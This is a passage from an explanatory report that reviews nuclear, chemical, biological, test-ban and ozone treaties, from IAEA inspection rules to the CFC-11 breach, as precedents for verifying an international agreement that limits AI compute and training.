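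Company action can therefore help with a slowdown, but it cannot support a halt. A company can promise only for itself, and it can withdraw the promise when a rival catches up, as Anthropic did in February. Even if all six signatories of the Accord kept their promises, nothing would restrain DeepSeek or a company founded next year. A law does restrain new companies, but only within the country that passes it, so other governments would have to restrain companies elsewhere.

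## How close have weapons treaties come to full coverage?

Nearly every country has accepted the treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and most have also ratified a ban on nuclear tests. An AI agreement will probably not have as many members for years, so these treaties are the best available evidence of what near-universal participation achieves. For each treaty, it matters which countries stayed out, how constantly anyone checks compliance, and what happened after a breach.

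| Treaty | In force since | Parties | Main states outside | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 191 | India, Israel, Pakistan | Regular inspection of declared nuclear material |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190 | Israel, Egypt | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Inspection of weapons stocks and chemical plants |
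| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Not in force | About 178 ratifications | United States, China, Russia, India and five other states whose ratification it needs | Worldwide sensors, but no inspections yet |

### Who stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. France and China joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

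The count of 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes North Korea, because the other parties have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. The annotated treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the same count. About 98% of United Nations members have joined. The only ones that never did are South Sudan and three nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan. A holdout can still join later, as South Africa did in 1991 after secretly building six nuclear bombs and dismantling them.

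States can join the treaty without accepting the fullest inspections. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had one in force in mid-2025, while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The agency no longer reaches any conclusion for 13 small states with an outdated agreement. Its "broader conclusion" is that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), notes that the IAEA has drawn this conclusion for 75 states. That is about 40% of the parties without a recognised right to nuclear weapons. For most of the others the evaluation is unfinished, which is not evidence of cheating.

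The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide to inspecting the strongest countries. The five recognised nuclear states open only the civilian sites they choose to inspectors, whereas an AI agreement would have to inspect the United States and China more thoroughly than anyone else. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles is a better precedent. Under it, each side's inspectors watched the gates of one of the other's missile plants around the clock. But that treaty covered a single class of weapon with no civilian use.

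### How the IAEA decides how often to inspect

The IAEA bases the frequency of its inspections on how quickly a government could turn a given material into a bomb. It starts with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It then estimates the conversion time, which is the time a state with everything else ready would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the standard values.

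| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

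A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center cites the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. For the most dangerous materials, detection can take longer than conversion. A government with plutonium metal might shape it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, while the agency's detection goal is one month. Critics also argue that a skilled designer needs much less than a "significant quantity" of material to make a bomb.

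Since the 1990s, the agency has adjusted this scheme to each country. Its analysts map every route the country could take to a bomb, including those that use undeclared plants, and estimate how long each would take. They call a route near-term if it takes up to two years and long-term if it takes five or more, and they check the shorter routes more often. A country that has earned the broader conclusion may get fewer inspections.

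Inspectors do not have to be present all the time, because they seal containers and leave cameras running so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has touched the material. The IAEA has reported a core group of about 275 regularly deployed inspectors for more than 1,300 sites, and they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. In 2024, the agency carried out just over 3,000 field checks, an average of slightly more than two per site.

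An AI inspectorate could use the same reasoning, but its deadlines would be much shorter, since a site with 10,000 H100s can exceed the MIRI draft's limit in little more than a day. Detecting a violation that quickly would require permanent instruments at every large site. At the IAEA's ratio of about five sites per inspector, covering the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts would also take 2,100 to 6,300 inspectors, though many of those centres have few or no AI chips.

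A significant quantity of plutonium also stays the same over the decades, because physics determines how much a bomb needs. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system keeps falling, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its version of this table.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and admitted IAEA inspectors to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. In practice, they checked only the material Iraq had declared. Thousands of people were working on uranium enrichment for a bomb in other buildings of the same complex and at sites the agency did not know about. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel, hoping to turn it into a bomb between inspections.

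The Gulf War of 1991 ended both efforts. Inspectors then returned with much stronger powers from the Security Council and uncovered the programme. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in the history of the inspection system. Until then the agency had mostly checked whether declared material was still where it should be, but afterwards it also had to check whether a country had undeclared material.

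The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors the means to look for undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and relevant research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material. In 2003 such samples revealed enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated it before allowing the sampling.

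An AI agreement would need these wider powers from the start, and the MIRI draft includes versions of most of them. But chips leave no equivalent of uranium dust, so once an operator has erased the logs and moved the model weights, an inspector can't find out what a server computed last month by swabbing it. Inspectors would have to rely on records made at the time, such as power measurements or signed logs on the chips.

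The protocol is also voluntary. A government can remain an NPT member in good standing without accepting it, as Brazil and Egypt have done. An AI agreement that left its strongest inspection rules to a separate document would risk members declining those rules in the same way.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement did not take effect until 1992. The inspectors' first samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

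In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex throughout the freeze, and the plutonium there remained in place. But North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium elsewhere, and the agreement collapsed after American officials accused it of this in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, counting the 89 days of notice it had already served in 1993.

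The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. China had opposed sanctions, and the United States was reluctant to attack a country whose artillery could reach Seoul.

Constant monitoring thus worked at Yongbyon, but North Korea pursued a bomb by another route. An AI agreement would face the same problem if inspectors watched every declared data centre but could not find a hidden one. North Korea also left the treaty with a reactor, spent fuel and trained staff that it had built up as a member. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would require a departing country to give up its large clusters first, although North Korea would hardly have complied with such a rule. Chip supply offers more leverage than the world had over North Korea, which mined its own uranium and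 built its own reactor.

### The Iran deal's one-year target

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) and the European Union based its limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Some people now propose using the same idea for AI. The deal aimed to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and to keep it there for ten years. Iran could operate up to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, and keep up to 300 kg of it as a gas compound.

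The one-year figure follows roughly from these numbers. Making a significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,350 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Producing the permitted stockpile had already taken about 950 of them, leaving 4,400. A first-generation centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 and would finish the remaining work in just under a year.

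Most of this work comes at the beginning. Going from 60% to 90% takes only about 60 units, which the same centrifuges could in theory finish in five days. The enrichment level a country is allowed to reach therefore matters a great deal, as would the level of model capability allowed under an AI agreement.

Iran accepted more thorough monitoring than any country had before without first losing a war. The IAEA measured enrichment continuously with instruments at the plants, and used electronic seals and cameras. Iran agreed to monitoring of its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25, so inspectors could follow the equipment and the material from the beginning. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. If it objected to a visit, a joint commission could settle the dispute by majority vote, and Iran had to give access within 24 days. That delay was acceptable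 for uranium, because its traces last for years. But in 24 days, 10,000 H100s could complete about twenty training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and their owner could erase the records.

Although only a few governments negotiated the deal, some of its rules also bound other countries. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, using its binding powers to end earlier sanctions and require all states to obey the new restrictions on trade with Iran (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A similar resolution on AI would also require countries that had no part in the negotiations to follow some of the rules.

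The resolution also included an unusual "snapback" provision that prevented Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

### From the American exit to the end of inspections

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021.

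Iran cut off inspectors' access in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no access to its centrifuge workshops since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Crisis Group reports that later in 2021 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that its "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of equipment and material, was declining. The agency still does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

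On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board in November treats the earlier UN resolutions as back in effect, though Russia and China dispute this. Iran had agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for new inspections, but declared that agreement terminated in November after the board passed another critical resolution.

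American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June and September, but none of the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that in November the Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling".

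The most worrying gap concerns the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that the agency estimates Iran had on the day the bombing began. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Satellite images showed regular traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material, but they cannot show whether it is still there. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Grossi also told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the damaged plants since June 2025. The bombing may therefore have set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also left inspectors not knowing what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched.

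Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors may not return to the damaged sites until the war is definitively over. He suspects that the agency wants to find out how well American weapons worked. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not also demand inspections without condemning the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran has not left the NPT, but members of its parliament were debating an exit in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). A bill introduced earlier in the year relies on the treaty's clause allowing withdrawal over "extraordinary events", which the MIRI draft also contains.

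The formal response took far longer than the Iranian deal's breakout time. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments report that the IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, then repeatedly put off reporting it to the Security Council to allow time for diplomacy. The board finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. The same step took five months in the previous case, according to MyJoyOnline. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that China and Russia voted against the referral and were not expected to support new penalties.

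An AI agreement that worked at this pace could not deter cheating, because fifteen months is longer than the response window in Gan's main example, even on the first day of a pause. Officials would have to agree in advance on the consequences of a finding of cheating, as negotiators did with the snapback of UN sanctions.

Iran's case also shows the risks of relying on force. Bombing an illegal AI project could destroy its chips, but if inspectors had to leave, other countries might not know where the surviving chips and copied weights had gone. And the attacks gave Iran's government a reason to suspect that inspection data would be used to choose targets. An AI agreement that combines inspections with a right to attack, as the MIRI draft does, would have to overcome the same suspicion.

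The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 is a separate problem, because inspectors cannot stop a major party from leaving a deal it decides is bad. A government that gives up its AI lead would want assurance that the next American president will not cancel what it was promised in return. The two sides would be more evenly matched than in 2018, however, because China could resume its own frontier training, while Iran could not threaten the United States with a comparable loss.

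Much of the monitoring used in Iran would transfer well to AI chips. Chip plants are easier to watch than centrifuge workshops, which can be small, and every new chip could carry a unique ID from the start. But uranium enriched to 60% has hardly any civilian use, so its presence alone arouses suspicion, whereas a data center may serve customers by day and train a prohibited model at night. Closing the data center would also cost its owner far more than disconnecting some centrifuges cost Iran.

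### Chemical weapons: routine visits and the unused challenge

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, including the great powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* gives the convention's membership in November 2026 as 193. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

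The OPCW monitors some sites more closely than others. While a member was destroying its weapons, inspectors stayed at the destruction plant continuously. By July 2023, when the United States finished, they had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants far less often. In 2019, they inspected 241 of about 5,000 industrial sites, an average of one visit per site every twenty years, though they visit the riskiest plants more often.

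The convention handles materials with both permitted and forbidden uses by banning any toxic chemical unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. For example, chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling barrel bombs. Inspectors can therefore assess whether a plant's equipment and purchases fit the products it claims to make. Compute accounting applies the same test to a data centre. But a chemical plant usually has to be re-equipped before it can make nerve agent safely, while a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software.

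A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. As far as public records show, no government has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. The request would be a public accusation, and the accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. Governments have preferred to ask questions quietly or to request technical help at sites on their own territory.

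The procedure might also be too slow for AI. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them past the site's perimeter. Together that is five days, compared with 24 hours in the MIRI draft. The website version of MIRI's treaty text would let a majority of a fifteen-member council approve an inspection, while the later paper requires consensus. Either rule would be harder to use than the chemical weapons treaty's, which lets inspections go ahead by default, and governments have not used even that. An AI agreement should therefore not depend on governments to make accusations. Frequent, randomly scheduled visits would let inspectors check a suspected site without anyone accusing its owner.

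### What Syria hid

Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. On 21 August that year, its forces attacked the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus with sarin, killing more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. Under threat of US air strikes, Syria accepted a Russian proposal to disarm and joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

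But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts found inconsistencies in it from 2014 on, and Bashar al-Assad's government kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that was identifying those responsible, so OPCW members voted the next year to let their own organisation identify them. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. American missile strikes in 2017, and joint strikes with Britain and France in 2018, punished particular attacks but did not make Assad give up what he had hidden.

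Inspectors did not find dozens of Syria's hidden munitions until May 2026, well over a year after rebels overthrew Assad. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August. The new government has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, and it wants its rights in the organisation restored. The same article warns that late payments by members, particularly the United States, may force the OPCW to cut back its work in Syria. Continuous inspection needs funding that no single government can delay.

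Russia, a more powerful offender, has faced even fewer consequences. At the OPCW's conference in November, Britain called it "the gravest threat to the Convention", citing the poisonings of Russian exiles and opponents and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia denies the accusations. Other members voted it off the organisation's executive council in 2023, but it remains a party to the convention and can veto Security Council action against it.

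Syria's undeclared bombs are a close parallel to undeclared chips. The OPCW could certify that Syria had destroyed everything on its list, but Syria had written that list itself. Inspectors for an AI agreement would have an advantage because they could check a country's chip register against the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers, whereas Syria made its own sarin from chemicals it bought from many countries. The advantage would be greater for new chips from monitored factories than for the millions that companies have already sold and resold.

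### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It has no inspection body. Its drafters thought that biological weapons had little military value and that inspectors could hardly tell a weapons laboratory from one that makes vaccines. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

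The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies, yet at about the same time it greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not get into the city to prove it.

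Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in violation of the convention. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit, but the visits ended within a few years and never included its main military laboratories.

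This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. In the illustration where each employee has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, one with 300 people would almost certainly be exposed. The Soviet programme had a hundred times as many people and kept its scale secret for about fifteen years. Its staff lived in closed institutes, could not travel freely, and knew only parts of the programme, so their decisions to keep silent were not independent of one another.

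Governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections in 1995, but the administration of George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, though many don't. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider verification again.

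Iraq's biological programme shows that supply records can sometimes make up for a lack of visible evidence. In the mid-1990s, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported in a single year nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq had no credible explanation and in July 1995 admitted that it had made biological agents. Similarly, if a company had bought 50,000 chips and could account for only 30,000, an inspector could ask where the other 20,000 were.

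Restrictions on AI research resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the nuclear treaty. In both biology and AI, the work can take place in a small building, looks like permitted work, and produces something that people can copy, such as a bacterial culture or a file of model weights. But AI also needs a scarce machine. Many companies make fermenters, while very few make AI chips. If better methods reduced the number of chips that a dangerous project needs to a handful, an AI agreement would lose that advantage, and its members would be relying on one another's promises to comply.

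### The test ban: 44 names on a list

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Negotiators chose the countries that had nuclear reactors and were taking part in the talks, so that the treaty would bind every country able to build a bomb. India objected during the negotiations that the rule pressured it to join, and refused to sign.

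About 178 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 countries listed in its annex have done so. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, it still lacks nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

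Such a rule fails because it requires every one of 44 governments to ratify. If each had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.98⁴⁴, or 41%. At 95% each, it would be 10%. In reality the decisions are linked, which can lower the chance further, because China may wait for the United States, and Pakistan for India. The NPT, by contrast, needed only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other countries to ratify, so France and China could not block it by staying out. It took effect less than two years after it opened for signature.

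The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna has already built most of its planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests from 2006 to 2017, including the first, whose yield was below one kiloton. Member states receive the data, so a small country does not have to trust American or Russian intelligence. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and the network might miss a very small explosion in a large underground cavity.

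Between 1998 and 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have conducted a nuclear explosion. The unratified treaty explains only part of this restraint. The older nuclear powers had data from hundreds of earlier tests and could use simulations instead of new ones, and testing had become politically damaging. The restraint is also fragile. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

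No comparable network could detect AI training from abroad. Seismic stations can pick up a nuclear explosion from another continent, but only nearby meters can measure a training run's heat and power draw well. Most of the equipment would have to be inside the monitored countries, with their consent.

Governments could still follow the same order, building a shared chip registry, training inspectors and testing power meters before any limit takes effect, and paying for this work through a preparatory body like the one in Vienna. They should also avoid a long list of countries that must ratify before the agreement takes effect. Only the two founding governments could prevent the MIRI draft from taking effect. If the draft also required ratification by Taiwan's main customers, every nuclear power and every country with a large data centre, any one of them could delay the limits while its own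 developers kept training models.

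## How did ozone and money-laundering rules reach nearly every country?

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1992 all three joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. North Korea followed in 1995. Rules against money laundering have spread about as widely without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the Paris-based body that sets them, has only 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. In both cases, governments that cared little about ozone or money laundering had a commercial reason to take part.

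### What a country lost by staying out of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A country outside the treaty would have benefited from other countries' cuts and could also have taken over the business of making CFCs.

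The negotiators dealt with this through trade restrictions. Under the amended text in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. The 1987 version had applied the export ban only to developing countries. Parties also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop buying those from non-parties.

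The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A coalition on AI would have the same difficulty. It could refuse to buy access to a forbidden model, but it could hardly recognise software or a drug designed with one.

The parties could exempt a non-party from the trade bans if they found that it was obeying the limits and had supplied data to prove it. According to UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, they granted Colombia this exemption at their fourth meeting, in 1992, a year before it joined. An AI agreement could include a similar exemption for Taiwan.

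### Money and extra time for poorer countries

Developing countries that used little CFC per person got ten more years to meet the first limits. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010. In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. The fund has since paid out billions of dollars.

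The dates in UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) show how membership grew.

| Date | Parties | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1989 | 30 | The treaty took effect, with the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community as parties |
| End of 1991 | 73 | The import ban had begun, and China had joined |
| End of 1993 | 130 | The export ban had begun, and India had joined |
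| End of 1999 | 171 | Rich countries had stopped making CFCs for most uses |
| September 2009 | 196 | Every UN member had joined |

The last two parties joined in 2012 and 2019, bringing the total to 198, according to the UN treaty database InforMEA. Membership grew fastest in 1992 and 1993, when 57 countries joined, although five of them were successors to Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which had already been parties. Pakistan joined two weeks before the export ban began. This timing is consistent with countries joining to avoid losing trade, but the fund was becoming established in the same years, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

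The Montreal Protocol and its parent convention became the first UN treaties to be universally ratified on 16 September 2009, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Treaties and Decisions*. Governments had adopted the protocol exactly 22 years earlier. It had covered the biggest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals since the early 1990s, and the last few dozen countries to join made hardly any difference to the ozone layer.

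Two rules helped the Montreal Protocol start early and keep up with the science. Under the first, it took effect once eleven parties with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no single small country could hold it up. An AI agreement could not simply copy the two-thirds threshold, because the United States alone has enough of the world's AI compute to meet it. The threshold would have to exceed 90% to make China's ratification necessary, so it would be easier to name both countries as ones that must ratify.

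The parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a qualified majority vote, which binds every party without new ratifications. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, and each country decides whether to accept it. UNEP's *Decision XXI/1* (2009) records that only 160 of the 196 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment ten years after its adoption. An AI agreement would need something like the majority vote to lower its compute thresholds.

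### Barrett's explanation

Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these terms made the ozone treaty self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by leaving and the remaining members would actually want to penalize one that did. Most trade sanctions don't meet the second condition because they also hurt the countries that impose them. The ozone treaty's members had a reason to keep the trade ban, because without it CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts.

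A simple calculation illustrates the first part. Let *T* be the value to a country of trading the restricted goods with the whole world, *s* the share of that trade that is with parties, and *c* the cost of obeying the limits. A country that joins keeps its trade with the parties but pays the cost, which leaves it with *sT* − *c*. If it stays out, it keeps only its trade with other outsiders, (1 − *s*)*T*. The protection of the ozone layer drops out because it gets that either way. Joining therefore pays when

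*s* > ½ + *c* ÷ 2*T*.

If the trade is worth 10 and compliance costs 4, a country should join once the parties account for 70% of its trade. If the fund pays the whole cost of compliance, 50% is enough. Each new member raises that share for the countries still outside, so the rest may join quickly after a slow start.

For an importer of AI chips, *s* would be close to 1 from the first day if the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all took part. This is AI's clearest similarity to ozone. CFC production was also concentrated, with the American company DuPont making about a quarter of the world's supply.

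The comparison fails on the cost of compliance. Chemical companies found other refrigerants and foaming agents fairly quickly and at moderate prices, and a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold. DuPont, which promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, could sell the replacements. For a more capable AI system, the only substitute is a less capable one. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it enormous wealth or military power would put *c* above *T*, so it would not benefit from joining even if every other country were a party. The formula also assumes that an outsider has to import the goods, but China is building its own chip industry.

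The United States also had good reason to cut CFCs even if other countries didn't. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have produced benefits of about $1.4 trillion. By contrast, a government that halted only its own AI developers would give up its lead and still face the danger from AI developed elsewhere.

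The extra time for poorer countries would be risky in an AI agreement. Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so the world could tolerate some CFC production in developing countries for another decade. Even so, the staggered deadlines encouraged smuggling, because dealers could buy CFCs cheaply where they were still legal and sell them in the United States. If one developer could cause a catastrophe, a country with ten extra years to comply is as dangerous as one that never joined. A fund to help poorer members would suit an AI agreement better, especially if it paid for access to existing models and for inspections.

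### CFC-11: a breach by a country inside the treaty

The best test of the Montreal Protocol came after every country had joined. The parties had agreed to stop making CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production was close to zero, and a network of remote stations showed the amount in the atmosphere falling steadily.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators slowly leak some CFC-11 every year, but to match the measurements, yearly emissions had to be about 13,000 tonnes higher than before, an increase of roughly a quarter. The team checked whether changes in the winds or the demolition of old buildings could explain the slowdown, and concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

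A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to record bursts of pollution from the mainland. They then used weather models to estimate that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because many industrial regions have no station downwind.

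Eighteen Chinese foam makers in ten provinces had meanwhile told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China inspected factories and tightened its controls, and the other parties did not impose trade sanctions. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, no higher than before the breach. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

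Exposure may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. The same stations also detected two chemicals that factories release or make alongside CFC-11, and emissions of both began to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11. Some of the illegal production had therefore probably stopped before anyone published the evidence.

Scientists published evidence of the rise in emissions more than five years after it began and located the source after more than six. Emissions returned to normal after about seven. The ozone layer could tolerate this delay because the extra emissions were only about 4% of the late-1980s peak and did their damage gradually. In the main example of Gan's model, however, other governments have at most a year to respond to a breach of an AI pause. A developer who went undetected for five years could have finished several frontier models.

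Stopping the breach also did not remove the CFC-11 already produced. Montzka and his colleagues estimated that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 remained in foam and equipment at the start of 2020 and would leak out over the following decades. That stock cannot grow, unlike the number of copies of a finished AI model.

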